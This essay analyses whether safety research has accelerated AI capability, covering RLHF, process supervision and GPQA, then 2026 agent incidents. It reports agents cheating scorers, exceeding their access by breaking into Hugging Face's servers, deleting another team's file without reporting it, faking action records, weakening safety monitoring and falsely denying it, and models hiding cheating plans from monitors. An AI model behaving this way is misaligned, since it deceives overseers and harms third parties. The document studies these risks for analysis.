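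Other evidence suggests that at least part of the improvement is real. In the audits, Opus 5.5's awareness figure was only four points higher than Opus 5's. It was seven points lower than Mythos 5.2's, yet the two models have almost the same sandbox rate. If recognizing tests were the main cause of the low rates, we might expect Mythos 5.2 to do noticeably better. This evidence is weak because there are only two models and both rates are already close to zero.

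O'Rahilly and Kaviani also report that recent Claude models still reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, though they then behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did. A model trying to look perfect in a test would probably stay inside, though it might consider a quick look outside acceptable, or think it harmless because the situation isn't real.

The most plausible explanation is that conduct and test recognition both improved, though how much each contributed to the lower rate is unknown. A more informative test would run the old and new models in the same sandbox with their recognition of tests suppressed. If the new model's rate stayed near 3%, that would be good evidence of better conduct. If it rose towards 39%, most of the apparent gain would have come from recognising the test.

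Even a real improvement would cover only one kind of behaviour. Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests of its work as an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared. Those tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products.

Developers can also reduce the danger without making a model more capable or better behaved. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple changes to the model's working conditions, such as describing the sandbox and its rules, reduced how often models reached outside it by up to 96%.

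## Safety research that became capability research

An experiment on a single model can't show what happens after a safety technique goes into a product and other companies copy it, so we have to look at history. The two most discussed cases, both involving OpenAI, are training AI systems on people's preferences and rewarding the individual steps of a model's reasoning. The systems used in both cases are long obsolete, so their scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

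### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding some actions more than others, and somebody has to define the reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a post from December 2016, gives an example of a poorly defined reward. A program playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets, so it learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

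Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, replaced the written definition with human judgement. Their method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), repeats three steps:

1. A person watches two short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring each moment of behaviour.
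3. The first program trains on the reward model's scores and produces new clips to compare.

If the scores of the moments in two clips add up to *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 1/(1 + e^(−(*R*₁ − *R*₂))). With totals of 5 and 3, for example, it is 88%. If the person picks the second clip, training adjusts the scores to raise the predicted chance of that choice. The researchers trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which those models disagreed most. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey of the field, reports that people needed to give feedback on as little as 1% of the program's actions.

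The safety motive for RLHF was explicit in 2017. People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't define, so a program that learns from their judgements might pursue what they want more faithfully. Christiano recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in how it might fail. He also wanted a working version so that people could move on to the harder problem of judging work too complicated for them to check.

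Those first experiments already showed the main weakness. OpenAI reported that one simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera. This looked like a successful grasp to the person judging the clips.

### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that could continue text but often failed to do what its user asked. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on answers that people had written. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model in small steps towards answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI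 called the result InstructGPT.

People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples to imitate. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The extra training used less than 2% as much computing power as GPT-3's original training.

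Some of the safety gains were substantial. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. But it did not improve significantly on tests of bias, and because it followed instructions better, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to, which made it more dangerous with some users.

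InstructGPT probably contained little knowledge that GPT-3 lacked. Early versions did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests until the researchers mixed some of GPT-3's original training material back in. InstructGPT's additional training made the knowledge already in the model easier for people to use. An exam-based measure of capability externalities, such as the one Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested, could therefore have missed this side effect almost entirely.

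OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way, on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that the chatbot had 100 million monthly users by January and had grown faster than any earlier consumer app. Google and Microsoft soon competed to release their own chatbots.

### How much RLHF sped up AI

In early 2023, Christiano estimated that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He called this a wild guess. He placed himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten.

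He thought this downside was worth accepting. Researchers can't learn how a basic method fails until someone has built it, and more ambitious proposals, such as debate between AI systems, use much of the same machinery. He also argued that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and the change would have been more abrupt when they caught up. He expected companies to adopt RLHF anyway once it affected their profits.

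The main reply was that ChatGPT had just shown how much RLHF mattered. One critic estimated that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to AI investment, and that the total for 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2% to 5%, but thought that a single year of it would bring powerful AI forward by less than a week. Overall, he guessed that AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money was going more directly towards general AI and because a race between Google and Microsoft could have large further effects.

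They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to its free, simple chat interface and to the public's ignorance of how far language models had already come. He thought training on good examples of dialogue would have worked about as well. The closest thing to a test is a comparison of two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on good answers, including those that reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and PPO. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. But text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings, so the comparison mainly tests the last stage of RLHF. OpenAI may also have changed the training data.

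Critics pointed instead to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which they believed Microsoft had built without RLHF. Its hostile behaviour in February 2023 suggested to them that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't a viable product. Others answered that Microsoft had trained it badly. The chatbot could also search the web, so users could influence it by planting text there.

Others might soon have developed RLHF, since the basic idea was not unique to OpenAI. Christiano, Leike and colleagues called their comparisons "very similar" to a method that Wilson and colleagues had published in 2012. Christiano said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that RLHF was going to happen at some point and that his work on it was "mostly a case of acceleration". *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several simpler alternatives, including direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's choices without a separate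 reward model. These came after InstructGPT had shown that the approach was valuable, so they are weak evidence of what would have happened without it.

Critics noted that no laboratory focused on capability had set up its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. Anthropic had one, but many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind used RLHF for its Sparrow chatbot in 2022, but the Sparrow team included Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early work on RLHF for language models. So the early adopters weren't really independent. I think that without this early work, RLHF would probably have been delayed by months or a few years, not decades, because it is a simple idea and companies badly needed a way to make their models follow instructions.

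One commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capability. Christiano answered that getting something sooner matters a lot, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. Both points are right, but developing RLHF sooner brings forward the capability gain as well as the safety benefit.

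On the podcast, Christiano was more openly troubled by the side effects. He described alignment as part of the "basket" of technologies that make AI useful, so improving it contributes to every other harm from AI. He thought the publicity around ChatGPT had probably been harmful on balance, though it had also prompted governments to prepare. He still expected alignment work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover significantly before it sped up AI development by as much as a year.

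He also argued that if the only reason to slow AI down were to leave more time for alignment, alignment research could never do net harm by speeding AI up. But work on an easy alignment problem can speed AI up and so use up time that somebody else needed for a hard one, as RLHF may have done.

### High scores and real help

By November 2026 Christiano was much more worried. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and he gave that year's Hinton Lectures, which Geoffrey Hinton hosts in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Hinton described RLHF as a temporary fix because training rewards a system for getting a high score rather than for helping people. *Expert warns AI could create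 confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes his advice to slow down immediately, which he explained as "not training GPT-7".

He had changed his mind about how close the danger was, but not about how RLHF could fail. On the podcast in 2023, he had already described a system that learns to work out which actions earn a high reward, and ends up deceiving people or taking control of the reward itself.

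A recent theoretical argument makes the problem more precise. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that earns a reward for completing a task and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the reward is 1 and the penalty is 2:

| Agent's behaviour (invented numbers) | Chance of success | Chance of being caught | Average reward |
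|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the rule | 40% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Breaks the rule | 90% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Breaks the rule and hides it better | 90% | 10% | 0.70 |

Training on this reward favours breaking the rule, increasingly so as the agent gets better at hiding. A monitor that caught 40% of violations would reduce the average reward for breaking the rule to 0.10, so training would favour obedience again, but only until the agent learned to evade that monitor too. Baum warns that more training can therefore make a system less safe. This argument doesn't establish how often this happens in real training, which depends on how much the agent gains from violations and how well the monitor works.

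RLHF delivered some of its intended safety benefits by making assistants more truthful, less abusive and better at following instructions. But Christiano had built it mainly as a first step towards supervising systems that people can't easily judge, and that work is unfinished. In an introduction to the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

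### Rewarding each step

The second case began with the problem that rewarding only the final answer can reinforce faulty reasoning. Suppose a model asked to calculate 3 × (4 + 5) writes that 4 + 5 = 8, and then that 3 × 8 = 27. Both steps are wrong, but the answer is right. Outcome supervision, which checks only the answer, would reward this solution. Process supervision checks each step and would catch the first mistake.

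The same difference could matter for safety. If people reward an AI manager only for profit, training may encourage fraud that nobody notices. Fraud should be harder to learn if they reward only steps they understand and approve of. Process supervision is also a form of scalable oversight, because checking a long piece of work one step at a time can be easier than judging it all at once.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used school maths problems to compare feedback on each reasoning step with feedback on only the final answer. Both led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but sound reasoning required step-by-step feedback or a reward model that imitated it. With their best method, 3.4% of correct answers had faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier method.

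In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported a larger experiment, on competition maths, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a model. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model to estimate the chance that each step was correct, then multiplied the estimates to score the whole solution. A ten-step solution scores 0.82 if the estimate for every step is 98%, but 0.25 if one of those estimates drops to 30%.

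The researchers then had a language model write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and let the reward model choose one:

| Way of choosing a solution | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 69.6% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 72.4% |
| Reward model trained on steps | 78.2% |

Safety researchers often worry about an "alignment tax", the performance lost in making a system safer. OpenAI said that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, at least in maths, because it made the model reason in ways people endorsed and also improved its results.

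The second half of that claim had much better support than the first. The experiment measured correct answers, and OpenAI inferred the alignment benefit from how the method works. The experiment didn't test whether the model became more honest or less likely to pursue a harmful goal. Someone could reasonably have called it a study of how to improve mathematical reasoning.

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Several of the 2023 researchers, including Hunter Lightman and Karl Cobbe, worked on it. OpenAI said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, but did not publish enough detail to show whether the training had rewarded individual steps. The two projects are therefore known to share researchers and subject matter, but it is unclear whether they share a specific technique.

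There is also evidence that a company can build a reasoning model without process supervision. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained DeepSeek-R1 in maths and coding using reinforcement learning that relied mainly on checking final answers. DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, partly because it was hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and partly because the model learned to exploit the reward model. Others would probably have built reasoning models without OpenAI's 2023 study of process supervision.

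Later safety research also complicated the idea that people should reward a model for reasoning they like. In March 2025 Bowen Baker, who had also worked on the 2023 study, and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalising a model for openly planning to cheat could teach it to hide the plan and keep cheating. The two results are compatible, because checking a line of algebra is different from punishing a suspicious thought. But OpenAI later tried to avoid rewarding the content of its models' reasoning, so that developers could still monitor it, which was almost the opposite of what the 2023 alignment argument recommended.

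Process supervision clearly helped in choosing correct maths solutions, but its contribution to later models and its effect on safety outside maths are unknown. Developers did gain a safety tool when reasoning models started writing out their thoughts, but this tool came from written reasoning in general, not from rewarding each step.

### From oversight experiment to exam

The use of GPQA changed even more visibly. Rein and colleagues created this set of 448 science questions in 2023 for experiments on scalable oversight. They wanted questions that experts could answer but skilled people from other fields could not, even with the internet. Experts got 65% right, while the non-experts, who spent more than half an hour on each question on average, got only 34%.

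That gap lets researchers simulate the problem of supervising a superhuman system. They can give a non-expert an AI assistant that knows more than the non-expert does, then use the experts' answers to check whether the non-expert can tell good advice from bad.

But a hard exam with reliable answers is also useful for advertising a new model. When OpenAI introduced o1, it reported a score of about 78% on the hardest part of GPQA, compared with about 70% for human experts. By the end of 2025, leading models scored above 90%. In these tests, the model answers the questions with no human overseer to help or mislead. Consistent with this, the 2024 study of safety benchmarks found a high correlation between GPQA and general capability.

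GPQA probably did little to speed up AI. It gave developers a harder target when older exams were becoming too easy, but they would have had good reason to create another if GPQA hadn't existed. Its main safety benefit would have to come from the oversight experiments.

### Famous cases and quieter ones

A case history has no control group. We can't observe when a product like ChatGPT would have appeared without OpenAI's 2017 work on RLHF, so every estimate of what the research changed depends on a guess about what other people would have done. That is why Christiano and his critics could agree on most of the events while their estimates of the effect differed several-fold.

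These cases are also a biased sample. People discuss them because the techniques or tests became important to the industry. Suppose one safety project in 50 leads to a large capability gain. If people mainly remember those projects, safety research will seem to speed up AI far more often than it does.

A fairer approach would be to follow everything a safety team published in a given year. In 2018, Christiano and others at OpenAI also proposed debate and amplification, which uses AI assistants to break a hard question into easier ones. Neither method led to anything like ChatGPT in the next few years. Christiano later said he had expected such methods to start working on much smaller models, and had underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100.

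Work on robustness is a clearer counter-case. Ren and colleagues point to methods that made models markedly more robust without necessarily making them generally more capable. For example, in 2024 Zou and colleagues described a "circuit breaker", which trains a model to disrupt its own internal activity when it begins to produce harmful material, while keeping that activity unchanged on ordinary requests. Across a range of attacks, this reduced the attacks' success rate by 87% in one open model and 90% in another, and scores on ordinary tests barely changed.

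Two of those researchers, Long Phan and Dan Hendrycks, also worked on the 2024 study of safety benchmarks, so they had a particular interest in methods of this kind. The defence was less complete than the first tests suggested. Later in 2024, human attackers who could spread a request over several messages got past it in most cases. Like other safety improvements, this one may also lead to wider use.

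Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is a less certain example. In a debate in early 2023, one safety researcher couldn't name any leading model that had become more accurate because of interpretability research. Another replied that it had helped to inspire a new design for language models. It is hard to tell whether that design has had much effect on the most capable systems, because companies no longer publish most details of how they build them.

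## Misuse and incidents with released models

The history of a safety technique can show how developers later used it, but not whether people were harmed more or less. If capability gains lower overall risk, harm from AI should fall as models improve, or at least the means of causing it should become scarcer. Nobody has a reliable count of the harm, but there is better evidence about the means, from tests of how models could help criminals and from records of AI agents acting against their instructions.

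### A filtered model that hacks better than the last one

In the 2024 study of safety benchmarks, more capable models had more of the knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to weaken this connection before publishing the weights of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Once the weights were public, anyone could run and retrain the model without Moonshot knowing.

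According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from both the model's training text and its reinforcement learning exercises. It hoped to make the model worse at attacks without making it worse at ordinary programming. It then ran an internal test in which models had to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled setting. The results appear in Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

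| Model | Score on the hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The filtering worked, doubling the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But people who replace Kimi K3 with the new model still get a tool that succeeds about two and a half times as often. The score rose by 48 points instead of the 57.5 it would have risen without filtering, so the filtering cancelled about a sixth of the increase.

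That fraction may be too low, because the same improvement in skill adds fewer points when a score is already near 100%. Exam designers often allow for this by comparing ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the success rate. On that scale, the filtering still cancelled only about 27% of the increase.

Moonshot's filtering did reduce its model's hacking ability, and a test of the filtering alone would show a safety gain, but general progress increased that ability by more. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included far more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Much of the new hacking skill probably came with the programming skill that Moonshot wanted to keep.

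In its defence, Moonshot says it doesn't want to publish weights that let hackers do more than they already can with the best available models. It also argues that open models let more organisations check their own software. The second argument is good, and a better hacking model could even reduce break-ins if defenders find and fix flaws first. The first is weaker, because a private model of equal skill comes with refusals and account bans that a downloaded model lacks. The test can't settle the matter, since it measured the ability to attack and not how many attacks followed.

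### Novices in a biology laboratory

A model can do very well on tests and still give people little practical help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had eight weeks to attempt a series of biology tasks, some of which involve skills that people could misuse. The models ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests.

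Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show whether AI helped or hindered.

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, however, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have hindered people somewhat or helped them a good deal, but it almost certainly didn't make them ten times as successful.

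The reasons people struggled suggest where newer models might help. On one task, the models often gave wrong answers, and a better model might well get them right. Other tasks depended on practical skill, and both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model. Improvements in written advice may help less with those tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because tools and users' skill with them will improve. A trained biologist may also get much more from a model than a novice does, since an expert can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question.

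Anthropic's judgements about its own 2026 models are less reassuring. Its lower threshold covers models that could help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, and its higher one covers models that could help with new kinds. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. These judgements do not contradict the trial, which measured what much older models did for novices.

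Safeguards can keep a dangerous ability away from most users. The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It lists the chance that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeds as 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 24 attempts on Astra or 11 on Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may ban the attacker first. But Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan found these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

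### How often agents cheat

Agents can also do harm that no user asked for. A common example is reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to satisfy whatever checks its work. Gray Swan also counts harmful shortcuts as this kind of harm. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

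Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
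| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of the evidence here supports the view that better models are safer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second for general capability, behind Fable 5.2. Both models rarely cheated. Newer models also cheated less than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Opus 5, and all of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

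But the order doesn't follow capability closely. Fable 5.2 is the more capable of the top two models and cheated about five times as often as Astra. OpenAI's cheaper model, Sol, also cheated less than Fable 5.2. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since the plausible range for Opus 5.5 alone is 1.2% to 7.8%. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models, which suggests that developers' choices matter as well as capability, as Wang and colleagues found with blackmail and leaks. Google's newest models were among the best on a different Gray Swan test, which measures resistance to hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

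Greater capability could reduce cheating directly, because an agent that can do a job honestly has less reason to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered tempting shortcuts. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that safety training prevents cheating only while the model can find an honest solution. A more capable model can solve more tasks honestly, but people also give it harder work, so it may still face tasks that tempt it to cheat.

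A rate measured on one set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking challenges and found that 37.1% of their apparent successes involved cheating. Explicit warnings and threats of failure reduced cheating considerably but didn't end it, and four models cheated more under some of these instructions. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found cheating in all five leading models it tested on similar work, and that most of them didn't admit it when asked.

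Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so models can't learn them in training. Models may still detect that they are being tested, and this possibility also makes Anthropic's low sandbox rates hard to interpret.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI gave METR's investigators access to the agents' messages and written reasoning.

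OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve hidden text as proof. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent internal model. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw didn't allow a break-in.

OpenAI intended the agents to work alone. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store, and began using the store as a message board. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days.

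Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text without breaking into the program. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they began a large joint effort to fool the scorer. Some searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found login credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day the agents became able to run their own programs on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help the other agents.

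As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody.

Less capable agents with the same willingness to cheat would probably have failed to find the hidden channel, let alone take control of another company's servers. The agents also divided up the work. One coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments, and other agents ruined their own chances of passing the test to run experiments for the group. METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time.

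The agents also worked on hiding what they did. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records of actions, all of which seemed to be small trials. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from earlier in 2026, includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception, but no incident in which an agent had taken effective steps to disable monitoring or erase its traces. One of the investigators of the July attack called it "a major warning shot" and possibly the last, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

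OpenAI also disclosed that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they kept compromising the company's systems after 13 July. In August it reported two more escapes from tests (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). On the same day, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had faked identities to plant malicious software.

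*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian health data portal in June, but the government heard about it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor. Later in October, OpenAI described two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it.

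### Rarer misbehaviour and larger incidents

An attack like the one in July can happen even when the rate of misbehaviour is low. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them, a lower rate than Fable 5.2's in Gray Swan's test. The models and tasks were different, so this isn't a fair comparison of their conduct. But a rate doesn't measure how serious the misbehaviour is, because 700 agents that each delete a file would produce the same percentage as 700 agents that attack another company together.

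Agents that work in groups can also influence one another. If each agent independently has a 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one of *n* agents cheats is 1 − 0.992^*n*, which is about 55% for 100 agents and more than 99.9% for 1,200. One agent's cheating may be enough to lead others to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat succeed. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, so catching the first cheat may not stop others from copying it.

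Capability also changes how serious misbehaviour can become. An agent that can't break into a server may try to cheat all day without causing a break-in. In this invented example, newer agents misbehave on a much smaller share of tasks, but people use them more, and a larger share of their misbehaviour becomes serious:

| | Older agents | Newer agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year | 1 million | 10 million |
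| Tasks with misbehaviour | 10% | 1% |
| Cases of misbehaviour | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Cases that become serious breaches | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Serious breaches expected | 1 every 10 years | 10 a year |

The rate of misbehaviour has fallen tenfold, but serious breaches have become 100 times as common. To keep serious breaches at the old level, developers would have to reduce the rate of misbehaviour from 10% to 0.01%. Under the expected-harm formula, average harm can also rise while the rate falls, but here nearly all the danger comes from a few events that a short test would probably miss.

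A more capable agent may also foresee that a shortcut will hurt somebody, but this helps only if the agent cares about the harm. In July, many agents understood that they were doing something wrong and continued anyway.

### Gaps in the record

The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that capable agents can cause kinds of harm that earlier agents could not, but much weaker evidence about whether total harm has risen. OpenAI's record looks bad partly because it published so many cases, and a company that hid its incidents would look better. OpenAI chose the dates that METR's investigation covered, and the two organisations agreed to leave out how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. Many of the worst cases happened during tests, some with models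 the public couldn't use, so they may not represent what customers experience.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints from users about AI agents. An AI classifier rated 79% of them as negligible or minor and 3.4% as irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many tasks went well, so they can't show whether problems are becoming more or less common.

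Researchers also cannot rerun 2026 with weaker models. Criminals would still have used older tools to attack computers, and people would have made their own mistakes in the work they gave to agents. Some benefits of better models go unrecorded, because a hospital that fixes a software flaw before anyone exploits it has no incident to report.
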